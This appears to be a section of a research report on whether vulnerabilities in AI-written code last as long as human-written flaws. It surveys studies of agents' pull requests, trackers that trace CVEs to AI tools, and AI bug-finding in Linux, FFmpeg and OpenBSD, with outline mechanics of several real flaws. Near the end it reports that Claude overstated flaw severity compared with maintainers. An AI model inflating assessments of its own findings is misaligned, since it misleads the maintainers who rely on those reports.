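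Most of the difference came from passwords and other credentials, which people left in the code more than twice as often as agents did, and from commands that run text as a program. The result deserves some weight because the people were working on projects that also used agents, during the same months. Still, only 1,225 human pull requests were in a language that Kraishan's search covered, so the human rate of 4.6% amounts to about 56 cases. Codex supplied well over half of the agents' pull requests. Claude Code had the highest rate, 9.5%, but its typical pull request was nearly ten times as long as a human one, which leaves more room for a match.

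The pattern search is also crude. It looks for SQL text built inside the call that runs it, so it could well miss `find_orders`, which builds the text one line earlier. It also can't find a missing bounds check, because there is no text to match.

To count reverts, Kraishan followed merged pull requests for 90 days:

| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
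| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin have revert rates that differ from people's by more than chance would explain. The human rate of one in nine seems surprisingly high for changes that projects had just accepted. Kraishan counted a pull request as reverted if a later commit touched the file it had changed most and mentioned a revert in its message. As described, this method would also count reverts of someone else's change to the same file, so agents that work in frequently changed files may look worse than they are.

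If a firm used AI to merge twice as many changes and still reverted the same share of them, it would have twice as many reverts.

People usually revert a change because it broke something, and a latent vulnerability by definition hasn't broken anything yet. Bug fixes are a slightly better guide to latent vulnerabilities, and agents do less well by this measure. Rahman and colleagues summarise a study of 218 projects in which Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for a confirmed fix to the same file within 30 days of a merge. The odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for human ones.

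Xia and Miller, in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), followed every line that agents and people added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Overall, people and agents changed or deleted agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones, but they corrected agent-written lines at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones.

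The rate of fixes depends both on how many bugs there are and on how quickly people find them, so agents' code may not have about 50% more bugs. If maintainers watch agents' code more closely, the same number of bugs would produce more early fixes and leave fewer bugs behind. Xia and Miller found that the gap in fixes opened almost immediately after the merge and then persisted, so the extra fixes are mostly for mistakes that people found at once. These mistakes are the least worrying for training, because a developer could learn of them within days.

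Some of the early fixes may just complete unfinished work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the code also made about 70% of the fixes. In the data of Rahman and colleagues, when Devin changed its own code, it typically did so less than three days after the merge. In 14 of 20 cases they examined, the change was part of the original job or a series of similar jobs. Over longer periods, people make most of the changes. They made 88% of the commits that later changed agents' code, close to the 83% that Sawada and colleagues found for files created by AI.

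### How measurement decides the verdict

Studies disagree on whether agents' code lasts as long as human code. Popescu and colleagues found that human commits kept all their lines more often than those of any agent they studied. Xia and Miller found no difference between how long agents' lines and human lines lasted. Rahman and colleagues found in *Will It Survive?* that agents' lines lasted somewhat longer, at least when every pull request counted equally.

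For their second paper, Rahman and colleagues reanalysed the 854,139 lines from their first study in 88 ways, each of which a reasonable researcher might have chosen. The lines came from 2,802 pull requests that 215 projects merged by the end of July 2025, and the researchers tracked the lines until the end of that year. They reported the results as hazard ratios. A ratio of 0.8 means that, on any given day, an unchanged line written by an agent is 20% less likely to change than one written by a human. They treated Devin separately from the other four agents, which people supervise more closely.

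| How the lines are counted | Devin | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every line once, including copied libraries and generated files | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Every line once, without those files | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Every pull request once | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| Every block of consecutive lines once | 1.56 | 0.83 |

People changed Devin's lines less than half as often as human-written lines by the first measure, but they changed its blocks of code more than one and a half times as often as human-written blocks by the last measure.

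The low figures in the first row come mainly from generated files and have little to do with agents. Projects often store files that a program generates, and they replace the whole file whenever they rebuild it. Most of the generated lines came from one file in a human pull request, which made human code seem to change constantly.

The swing in Devin's figures after that comes mainly from a single pull request to pdfme, a tool for making PDF files. It added 36,537 lines, or 42% of all the lines Devin wrote in the data, and people changed very few of them. This pull request dominates the result when every line counts equally, but has no more weight than a two-line repair when every pull request counts equally.

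Researchers must also choose how to estimate uncertainty. One commit that reformats a file can change hundreds of lines, but those changes are not independent evidence. When Rahman and colleagues treated each line as independent, 15 of the 22 analyses that compared code across projects showed that Devin's code changed sooner. Only three did when they allowed for lines from the same project changing together, about as many as when they shuffled the labels at random.

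Projects also differ widely. In one project, people had changed 17% of the supervised agents' lines and 93% of the human lines. In another, they had changed 73% and 1%. An agent that works mostly in projects where code changes often will seem to write short-lived code, so it makes sense to compare code only with other code from the same project. Rahman and colleagues applied Popescu and colleagues' method to their own data and partly reproduced the result. After three weeks, people had changed more of Devin's and Claude Code's lines than of human lines. Within the same projects, however, only Copilot's code differed from human code, and it lasted longer.

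One fairly solid result is that the code of the four supervised agents lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses, showed no clear difference in 19 and changed sooner in one. Copilot accounts for most of the effect. For Devin, 40 of 44 analyses showed no clear difference, but this is weak evidence that there is none. Only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code, so a comparison within projects would have missed any difference smaller than threefold.

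The finding about bug fixes is less certain. To count fixes, researchers have to sort thousands of commits by purpose, and a simple rule that searches for words such as "fix" can easily misclassify them. For example, one commit titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow" only reformatted 128 lines that Devin had written. Rahman and colleagues first used such a rule and found that agents' code was corrected less often than human code (a hazard ratio of 0.68). When they used language models to read the commits, they found that it was corrected more often (1.37). Neither result was statistically significant.

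That doesn't refute Xia and Miller. Their sorting of commits agreed almost perfectly with human judgement on a sample of 100, and the better method's 1.37 is fairly close to their 1.49. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' result is in the same direction. So agents' code probably did need somewhat more early repairs, though the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

### No worse than human code, on what researchers can measure

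Much of this evidence favours the agents. Their pull requests contained fewer obvious security mistakes than human ones, maintainers reverted the work of most agents no more often than people's, and the code lasted at least as long. At least in popular open-source projects in 2025, agents did not fill projects with bad code that maintainers soon had to remove.

Kraishan suggests that the good results may arise because agents write cautious, conventional code, or because people give them small, well-defined tasks. In the second case, agents might do worse than people on the same work. People also review the agents' code before it is merged, so these studies measure the combined result of agent and reviewer. If people now check less, as Sun and colleagues report, results from early 2025 may be too favourable. Agents have also improved since then, which would have the opposite effect.

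The comparisons also cover only problems that a project noticed or a simple search could match. The three security searches, by Liu, by Kraishan, and by Schreiber and Tippe, covered only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, so they could not have detected a missing bounds check in an agent's C code. The best evidence for bug lifetimes of three to four years comes from C and C++.

### Observation periods of a year or less

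| Study | Observation period | What it follows | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Tippe | None (one snapshot) | Files | Weaknesses in 12.1% of AI-attributed files |
| Popescu and colleagues | 3 days to 3 weeks | Commits | Human commits keep their lines slightly more often |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 30 days | Pull requests | Odds of a follow-up fix 1.62 times as high for agents |
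| Kraishan | 90 days | Pull requests | Reverts of 6.1% to 14.5% for agents, 11.5% for people |
| Sawada and colleagues | 6 months | Files | People do 83% of later work on AI-created files |
| Rahman and colleagues | 5 to 12 months | Lines, blocks, pull requests | Supervised agents' code lasts as long or longer; Devin's unclear |
| Xia and Miller | Up to 12 months | Lines | Same rate of change, 49% higher rate of corrections |
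| Liu and colleagues | Mostly under 9 months | Problems found by scanners | 22.7% still present; no human comparison |

These studies followed almost none of the code for more than a year. Liu and colleagues include a few older cases, such as a web request without a time limit that Devin wrote in December 2024 and was still in the code in 2026, but more than half of the problems they tracked were under three months old. If the flaws followed the earlier curve for C and C++ vulnerabilities, only about a fifth would be found within a year.

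Even a study that follows agents' code and human code for the same length of time compares only the mistakes that surface early. Agents could make fewer of these than humans do but more that take longer to surface, or the reverse, and the figures in the table would not include the later mistakes.

Researchers could already run longer studies, because version histories remain available and the code that Rahman and colleagues followed until December 2025 is now almost a year older. They could also record which changes to that code fixed security flaws rather than other bugs. Security fixes will be rare at first, so researchers would need many more projects than the 31 in which Rahman and colleagues could compare Devin with people.

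### What an untouched line can hide

These studies track whether code is reverted, fixed or changed, and those measures don't separate sound code from code with a flaw that nobody has noticed. The netfilter code that leaked memory for 19 years would have counted as long-lasting. Suppose an agent wrote the flawed `find_orders` in May 2025 and nobody has touched it since. It would count as a success because nobody reverted or fixed it, and its lines have survived longer than many written by people. The repaired version would have the same record.

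Changes are also hard to interpret. If somebody renames a variable in `find_orders`, most of these methods record a modification even though the vulnerability is still there. Nearly a fifth of the edits that Rahman and colleagues recorded changed only the spacing, and they estimated that only about a quarter of the commits that changed code repaired a defect, regardless of who had written the code. But a method that tracks only the original lines would miss a repair that only adds new ones, as a bounds check often does.

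The studies of how long lines last suggest that people don't replace AI-written code quickly enough for many flaws to vanish before anyone finds them, which was a question in the earlier calculations. Five to twelve months after the merge, about four fifths of the agents' lines were unchanged, compared with three quarters of the human lines. Changes to the code's structure, which are the most likely to remove a flaw by accident, had reached only about 15% of the agents' lines.

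## Vulnerability records: disclosed flaws traced back to AI tools

Researchers can also start with a disclosed vulnerability and work back to who or what wrote it. As in the studies of code lifetimes, they find the commit that fixed the flaw and trace the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced it. They then check the introducing commit for signs of an AI tool. Every case they find this way is a flaw that somebody thought worth reporting, not just a scanner's warning.

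### Vibe Security Radar

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public tracker of such cases, which a university security lab started in May 2025. (Vibe coding means letting an AI tool write software without reading the code closely.) Vibe Security Radar has roughly these steps:

1. Collect advisories, which are public notices about vulnerabilities, from GitHub, the National Vulnerability Database and other sources.
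2. Find the fixing commit through links in the advisory or by searching GitHub for its number.
3. Run `git blame` on the files that matter for security.
4. Check the blamed commits for traces of about 40 AI tools, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address.
5. Have a language model work out what caused the flaw and judge whether the AI-labelled commit really introduced it.

The last step is necessary because `git blame` often points to the wrong commit. AI agents reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, according to *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026).

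Georgia Tech's monthly counts, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* and Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* report, rose quickly:

| Period | AI-linked vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| May to December 2025 | about 18 |
| January 2026 | 6 |
| February 2026 | 15 |
| March 2026, to the 20th | 35 |

By 24 March, the total number of flaws traced to AI tools had risen from 74 to 78, out of 46,831 advisories. Of the 78, 43 were of high or critical severity. The project had a fix for only 24% of the advisories, so it could trace at most about 11,200 of them.

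Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, told Infosecurity Magazine that this is mostly because Claude Code always leaves a signature, whereas Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. The figures therefore can't show which tool writes the safest code.

### A flaw in OpenClaw, from commit to fix

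One of the 78 cases is CVE-2026-31998, a flaw in OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. In the plug-in for Synology Chat, the owner could choose to accept messages only from people on a list. If the owner chose this setting but left the list empty, the plug-in accepted messages from everyone. Code like this would have that effect:

```ts
if (allowedUserIds.length > 0 && !allowedUserIds.includes(sender)) {
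    reject(sender);
}
```

A test that puts Alice on the list and checks that Bob can't get in would pass. But when the list is empty, the first condition is false and the code rejects no one. Anyone who could send messages through Synology Chat could then give the assistant orders and make it use its tools.

Georgia Tech SSLab attributes the flaw to Claude Code, a verdict that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 checked. The CVE's description lists affected versions rather than commit dates, but OpenClaw seems to number its versions by date, which narrows things down:

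| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 February | Version 2026.2.19, without the flaw |
| 22 February | Version 2026.2.22, the first with the flaw |
| 23 February | Version 2026.2.23, the last with the flaw |
| 1 March | Version 2026.3.1, without the flaw |

If the list of affected versions is complete, the commit that introduced the flaw entered the product between 19 and 22 February, and the fix entered no later than 1 March. The flaw therefore lasted about ten days at most, and perhaps only two or three. That is short enough for an AI developer to use the flaw as training feedback for its next model.

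But OpenClaw is far from typical. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked* counted 413 CVE records that named it by 6 May 2026, only 164 days after the project first shipped. People were evidently searching it very hard for flaws, and none of those flaws could be much more than five months old.

### A lower bound, but not a rate

Zhao estimates that the true number of AI-written vulnerabilities is five to ten times what the project detects, or roughly 400 to 700. The estimate is based largely on OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories in March. Its developers relied heavily on vibe coding but had removed most traces of the AI tools, so Zhao's team could confirm only about 20 cases.

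If AI tools wrote all 300 flaws, the project missed 14 out of 15 of them. A factor of five to ten presumably allows for some flaws that people wrote and for other projects that keep more of the labels. That factor is an informed guess, since nobody has measured how often other projects remove the labels.

Zhao also warned The Register against dividing the 74 cases by the number of advisories. Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub, so AI-written code would have to be implausibly safe to account for only 74 of some 50,000 vulnerabilities. Zhao concludes that the low number reflects "detection blind spots, not superior AI code quality".

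The conclusion is sensible, but the number would be low even without blind spots, because most newly disclosed flaws are in old code. At the constant discovery rate assumed in the earlier calculations, about 11% of the flaws disclosed today are under six months old. If AI tools wrote 4% of the code in those six months and none before, and their code were exactly as vulnerable as people's, we would expect them to account for about 0.5% of disclosed flaws. The project's 78 cases are 0.7% of the advisories it could trace. The count is therefore very weak evidence about whether AI-written code is safer.

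The count of 78 cases is a "strict lower bound", as Georgia Tech SSLab calls it, only if every attribution is correct. If an agent copies an old library into a project, `git blame` lists the agent as the author of every line. One of the 78 cases is a flaw in pdfme, a PDF tool to which Devin added 36,537 lines in a single pull request. When pdfme unpacks a small compressed file, the flaw can let it fill the computer's memory. SSLab attributes the flaw to Devin, but if Devin brought in existing code, a person may have written it years earlier. Such errors would make some flaws look AI-written and newer than they are.

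### Judging authorship from the code itself

Labels wouldn't be needed if software could recognise AI-written code by its style. Zhao's team is working on this. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran such a detector on code changes made from January 2022 to mid-2025 in the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, and on more than 7,000 changes linked to CVEs.

The detector attributed more than three quarters of the vulnerabilities to people. Those it attributed to AI were about as severe, with a median score of 7.0 out of 10, compared with 7.1 for those attributed to people. Attackers could exploit 86.8% of the AI-attributed vulnerabilities over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human-attributed ones. AI's share was highest for CWE-1236 (50.7%), in which a spreadsheet program runs text from an exported file as a formula, and CWE-916 (43.1%), weak protection of stored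 passwords.

Unfortunately, the detector is too inaccurate to support most of this. It combines five existing detectors for AI-written text. On a test set that was half human and half AI, it was right 71.8% of the time, when guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Its precision and recall imply that it labels 72% of AI-written files as AI, but also 29% of human ones. If the true share of AI-written code is *p*, then

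share labelled AI = 0.72*p* + 0.29(1 − *p*)

The detector would label 29% of the files as AI-written even if they contained no AI-written code. It attributed less than 25% of the vulnerabilities to AI, so its results are consistent with people having written all of them.

The detector also estimated AI's contribution to the popular projects at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, which is hard to believe because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. Part of the reason may be that the human half of the test set consists of code from 2008 to 2010, so the detector's error rate on modern human code could be quite different from 29%.

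The results also contradict each other. The breakdown by programming language shows AI introducing more vulnerabilities than it fixed in every language, but the breakdown by date shows it fixing more than it introduced for most of the period. Wang and colleagues say in their summary that AI-introduced defects last longer when people review them superficially, but their results include no data on how long defects lasted.

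### AI agents in the fixes

AI tools also help to repair vulnerabilities. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) covers all 35,774 advisories that GitHub's staff had reviewed by 23 September 2026. Advisories often link to the commit that fixed the flaw, so the researchers searched those commits for traces of coding agents.

They found 498 advisories with such traces and discarded 29 because the supposed agent was a human contributor named Devin. Of the remaining 469, 448 cited a commit that credited AI with some of the work. Most of these commits named Claude, though in 31 cases the credit was only a general phrase such as "AI-assisted". The other 21 cited a commit that added instructions or settings for an agent, which doesn't show that an agent wrote the repair.

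AI-linked fixes became common very quickly:

| Period | Share of advisories with traces of an agent |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.05% |
| 2025 | 1.0% |
| January to June 2026 | 1.8% to 3.7% a month |
| July to September 2026 | 6.4% to 9.9% a month |

These shares are probably too low, because many projects squash a pull request into a single commit when they merge it, which can delete the co-author line. But a label shows only that an agent took part, and the linked commit is sometimes a test or a copy of the fix applied to an older version.

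The study covers who repaired the flaws, but not who introduced them or how long they had been in the code. It does measure how long GitHub took to review an advisory after its first publication. Advisories with AI-linked fixes were not reviewed faster. On the more common of two routes, their median wait was 7.4 days, compared with 6.0 for other advisories from the same months. Waits grew for both groups in 2026. For other advisories on that route, the median rose from 0.4 days in January to 41.4 in September, probably because many more were arriving. Even the September wait is short compared with the several years that flaws can remain in code.

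### What drives the rising counts

The radar's count rose nearly sixfold between January and March 2026, and the growth in AI-written code is an obvious reason. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code's share of public commits was still increasing.

People were also disclosing many more vulnerabilities overall. According to Segal and colleagues, GitHub's reviewed advisories never exceeded 422 a month in 2025, but numbered between 1,366 and 1,704 a month from March to July 2026. Even if AI tools had caused the same share of disclosed flaws throughout, the number linked to AI would have more than tripled. Some of the extra searching for flaws focused on a few projects. OpenClaw accounted for five of the ten newest entries on Georgia Tech SSLab's dashboard in late March.

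Better labelling also raises the count. If a programmer switches from Copilot's inline suggestions to Claude Code, the radar would record an increase even if AI writes no more of the code than before, because the AI-written flaws now carry a signature.

Finally, some records describe flaws that don't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented CVEs still reached the US government's database. The radar requires a fixing commit, which should keep out most invented flaws, but simple counts of CVEs lack this filter.

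The monthly figures can't separate these causes. Dividing the AI-linked cases by all the traceable advisories from the same month would remove much of the effect of extra searching, if people searched AI-written and human-written code equally hard, but it wouldn't correct for changes in labelling.

### Why the records can't yet give a lifetime

Anthropic released the first preview of Claude Code in February 2025, so any flaw that the radar correctly attributes to it was at most 13 months old by late March 2026. Most were probably much younger, because the amount of AI-written code has grown fast.

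It might seem that the average age of these flaws would at least hint at how long AI-written flaws last. It hardly does. Suppose researchers follow code for exactly one year and that people find its flaws at a constant rate. The flaws found during that year would have these average ages:

| True mean lifetime | Average age of flaws found in the first year |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.0 months |
| 4.1 years | 5.8 months |
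| 20 years | 6.0 months |

With 78 flaws, chance alone would typically shift the average by about 0.4 months, so the ages couldn't be used to tell whether the mean lifetime was four years or twenty. The flaw in OpenClaw's Synology plug-in, which lasted ten days at most, is consistent with every row of the table.

The rows differ in the share of flaws found within the year, which is 63% in the first, 22% in the second and 5% in the third. To calculate that share, researchers would need to know the total number of flaws the AI tools introduced, including those still latent, which no vulnerability record contains.

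More years of records will help, but only if the labels showing AI involvement are preserved. Segal and colleagues recommend that projects keep an agent's attribution when they squash commits, and that advisories include a separate field for AI involvement. Otherwise, a flaw that an agent writes in 2026 may be discovered in 2030 with nothing in the project's history to connect it to an AI model.

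## AI bug-finding in deployed software: whether discovery is getting faster

At the pace of discovery in the 2010s, a typical vulnerability introduced in 2026 would surface around 2030. Discovery may well be faster now that AI models do much of the searching. In 2026, they found flaws in some of the world's most heavily tested software that people and fuzzers had missed for as long as 27 years. If somebody ran the same models on everything that coding agents write, a typical flaw could soon surface in less than four years.

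AI bug-finding is the most serious objection to assuming that future bugs will last as long as past ones. But a flaw found after 27 years still lasted 27 years. How long flaws last in AI-written code depends on how soon people search the new code and how soon they fix the flaws they find.

### How an AI model looks for a flaw

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic searched open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic at first gave this model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. The procedure is surprisingly simple:

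1. Researchers put a project's source code on an isolated machine where the model can also run it.
2. The model ranks the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet gets a 5.
3. Many copies of the model start work, each on a different file so that they don't all find the same flaw. Their instructions amount to little more than a request to find a vulnerability.
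4. Each copy reads the code, guesses what could go wrong and runs the program to check. It reports either nothing or a flaw together with an input that triggers it.
5. A fresh copy reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and important.

Running a C or C++ program on the input that supposedly triggers a bug filters out most false alarms, because a tool called AddressSanitizer detects when the program accesses memory it shouldn't. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier model had found, all 112 were real. No such automatic check exists for a flaw like the one in OpenClaw's Synology plug-in, because confirming it requires knowing who was supposed to have access.

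A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg shows what this kind of search can do that fuzzing can't. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each block of pixels. Simplified, the code did this:

```c
uint16_t owner[BLOCKS];     /* 65535 means "no slice yet" */
int slice;                  /* no upper limit */

if (owner[left] == slice)   /* also true for slice 65535 */
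    use_pixels(left);
```

FFmpeg uses a table to record which slice of a frame each block belongs to. The table's entries can't exceed 65,535, and 65,535 marks blocks that belong to no slice. If a frame has 65,536 slices, the last one gets the same number as that marker. FFmpeg then treats a block outside the picture as part of the slice and writes to memory that it shouldn't touch. Real videos have a handful of slices per frame, so a fuzzer that makes random changes to them has practically no chance of hitting the flaw. Someone who reads the code and notices that slice numbers and table entries have different limits can build a file that triggers it.

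The original mistake dates from 2003, but it became exploitable only in 2010, when someone reorganised the code. Carlini and colleagues count the bug's age from 2010, which gives 16 years. A study that counted from the earliest contributing commit would get 23.

The oldest flaw described was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD that answered network connections. It depended on two mistakes. In code from 1998 that handles acknowledgements of received data, a missing check let the other machine specify a starting position far outside the valid range, which was harmless by itself. Further on, the code could write through a null pointer, but only if the starting position was below one number and also above a larger one. No number meets both conditions in ordinary arithmetic, but OpenBSD compared positions by subtracting them, and for a position about two billion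 away, the subtraction overflowed and both comparisons came out true.

The thousand runs that included this discovery cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings, so each finding cost a few hundred dollars on average. The price may already be lower. In his 2026 talk *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, describes an unnamed searcher who spent $10,000 and three days on 200 targets. The search produced 108 verified critical findings, at less than $100 each.

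### Linux: from 500 CVEs per release to nearly 2,000

Each Linux kernel release from 6.9 to 6.19 fixed about 500 CVEs. Version 7.0, released in spring 2026, fixed roughly 1,200, and version 7.2 nearly 2,000. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* took these numbers from a graph Kroah-Hartman posted before a September talk. TechSpot (2026) put version 7.2 at just over 1,500. it-daily's *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026) gives both figures and dates the higher one to 1 September, so the count for 7.2 was probably still growing.

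AI tools are the obvious cause of faster bug discovery. In early April, Willison (2026) quoted Kroah-Hartman as saying that AI-generated security reports had gone from obvious rubbish to good and real: "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched."

CVE counts by calendar month are a bad guide to this change. According to Kroah-Hartman, in *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, the kernel developers assigned about 100 CVEs a week in 2025. LWN's *Weekly Edition for April 16, 2026* (2026) gives 64, 191 and 171 for the first three months of 2026, or only 33 a week. In July, 432 appeared within two days. Kroah-Hartman, posting as Greg KH (2026), explained the batch on a mailing list: six weeks of conferences and vacations had put him far behind with his reviews, and he had finally found some time at the weekend. Counting by release avoids this problem because it depends on when developers fixed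 a flaw, not when someone assigned the CVE.

Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation, explained in the same discussion that the kernel developers also give a CVE number to any bug they can't rule out as a vulnerability. They have done so since before version 6.9, so the policy can't explain the increase, but it does mean that many of the 2,000 flaws could probably never have hurt anyone.

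Most of these CVEs are minor. Greg Kroah-Hartman estimates that an administrator who ignores CVEs in files that a normal system doesn't use needs to consider only about 10% of them. Many of the ignored CVEs are in drivers for hardware that hardly anyone still owns. Developers have dealt with some of these by deleting the code, including all support for ISDN, an old system for sending data over telephone lines.

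In May, Kroah-Hartman told a journalist that he saw no "real uptick in our actual bug fixes", according to *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*. By Beale's count, however, code more than six months old received 2.5 times the normal number of fixes in the second quarter. Beale's count is better evidence than Kroah-Hartman's impression, because the kernel accepts about 13,000 changes per release and it would be easy to overlook an extra thousand fixes. By July, Kroah-Hartman was writing that the number of flaws found by AI was still rising and that clearing them up would take at least 18 months.

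### Are the newly found flaws older?

Kroah-Hartman's graph shows when developers fixed the flaws but not how long the flaws had existed, as a commenter on his post pointed out. Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh, added that version 5.15, from October 2021, introduced the most CVEs.

A better clue comes from Sultan Alsawaf, who works on the kernel at CIQ, a Linux distributor. Alsawaf (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, had Claude models sort all 481 kernel CVEs published between 1 July and about 23 July. Cheap models discarded the clearly harmless ones, more expensive models studied the rest, and a final round tried to refute whatever still looked serious. None of the 481 justified an emergency update for everyone, but nine were serious for people with particular hardware or settings. For each of these, Alsawaf gives the version that introduced the flaw:

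| Where the flaw was | Introduced in | Released | Age in July 2026 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iSCSI storage server, login text | 3.1 | October 2011 | 14.7 |
| Intel network card driver | 3.19 | February 2015 | 11.4 |
| AMD memory encryption, debugging | 4.16 | April 2018 | 8.3 |
| iSCSI storage server, password check | 6.0 | October 2022 | 3.8 |
| 9p file sharing | 6.0 | October 2022 | 3.8 |
| AMD memory encryption, guest isolation | 6.10 | July 2024 | 2.0 |
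| ksmbd file server | 6.11 | September 2024 | 1.8 |
| Library for network file systems | 6.12 | November 2024 | 1.7 |
| IP-TFS network encryption | 6.14 | March 2025 | 1.3 |

The median age of the nine flaws is 3.8 years and the mean is 5.4. Before the surge, Alexopoulos and colleagues had found a median of 3.7 years and a mean of 4.7 for Linux CVEs. On this evidence, the flaws fixed in July 2026 were about as old as those fixed in the 2010s. But nine flaws is a tiny sample, and it leans towards old ones because Alsawaf left out flaws that affected only a narrow range of versions.

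The average age of flaws when they are found can stay the same even if discovery becomes much faster. If everyone suddenly searched three times as hard, they would at first find three times as many flaws, with the same mix of ages as before, because the latent flaws would be the same. The average age would fall only later, as fewer old flaws remained.

The average age of flaws at discovery can even rise for a while if new tools find flaws that old ones couldn't. Suppose a 20-year-old program has gained flaws at a steady rate. At the old discovery rate, the latent flaws that people know how to find are about four years old on average. Flaws that no earlier tool could find have accumulated since the program was first written, so they are ten years old on average. If AI now finds both kinds in equal numbers, its discoveries are seven years old on average. Alexopoulos and colleagues looked for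 such a rise after kernel developers adopted fuzzing and didn't find one.

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw and the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw are clearly from this backlog. Carlini and colleagues write that many of the flaws Mythos Preview found are ten or twenty years old, but they chose which ones to describe, and old flaws attract more attention. Some of the flaws it found are newer. One is in libgcrypt's code for ML-DSA, a signature scheme that the US government standardised in August 2024, so the flaw can hardly be more than about two years old.

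### Catching flaws before release

Clearing the backlog makes existing software safer, but it doesn't shorten the life of a flaw that a coding agent will write next month. To catch that flaw early, somebody has to search the new code, preferably before release. Carlini and colleagues expect this to become normal in the long run. A company that can search its whole product for a few thousand dollars can presumably afford to search each week's changes.

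Evidence that flaws are already being caught before release is harder to find, because such flaws usually get no CVE, though Alsawaf's list does include several that were only in very recent development versions of Linux, not the current stable ones. The drop Beale found in follow-ups to very recent fixes may be another sign of early detection, but it has other possible explanations.

So far, the measured increase in discovery is mostly in old code. If the discovery rate for new code had also tripled, the earlier calculation would give a mean lifetime of 1.4 years. That is a reasonable guess about the near future, but it hasn't been measured.

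### Was it the model or the money?

Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme uses its Mythos Preview model to secure important software. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the programme's first weeks. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

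Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was less sure about the model's advantage in finding them. Across 21 notable organisations, high- and critical-severity CVEs reached 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much searching.

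The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on their code when Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities, of which one was real and of low severity. Curl's lead developer concluded that the new model was no better at finding issues than the earlier tools. But curl is only one project, and its code is unusually well checked, so there may have been little left to find.

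A better model and people searching harder would both shorten the lifetime of flaws by exposing them sooner. The cause matters only for whether discovery stays fast. If money made most of the difference, discovery will slow down again when the credits run out, whereas a better model will still find more flaws next year and will probably cost less to use.

### Thousands of reports and few patches

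Anthropic's own search of open-source software has run into a different problem. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for all its models as of 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models reported | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
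| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic knows of patches for only 12% of the reported flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted 421 patches on the same dashboard after an update in late August, so maintainers patched about 21 flaws a week over the following ten weeks. Even if nobody reported another flaw, patching the remaining 4,458 at that pace would take four years, which is about as long as flaws used to last.

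The estimate is pessimistic in some ways. Projects sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to notice the fix. Some of the unreviewed reports may be wrong, and maintainers will reasonably decide not to fix some of the others. But there are also more than 30,000 possible flaws that no outside firm has reviewed.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called it "fishy" in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has since published more details, but in September Garrity found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard and only 202 marked as fixed in the detailed ledger. Claude also overstated the severity of flaws. Among those that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that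 way.

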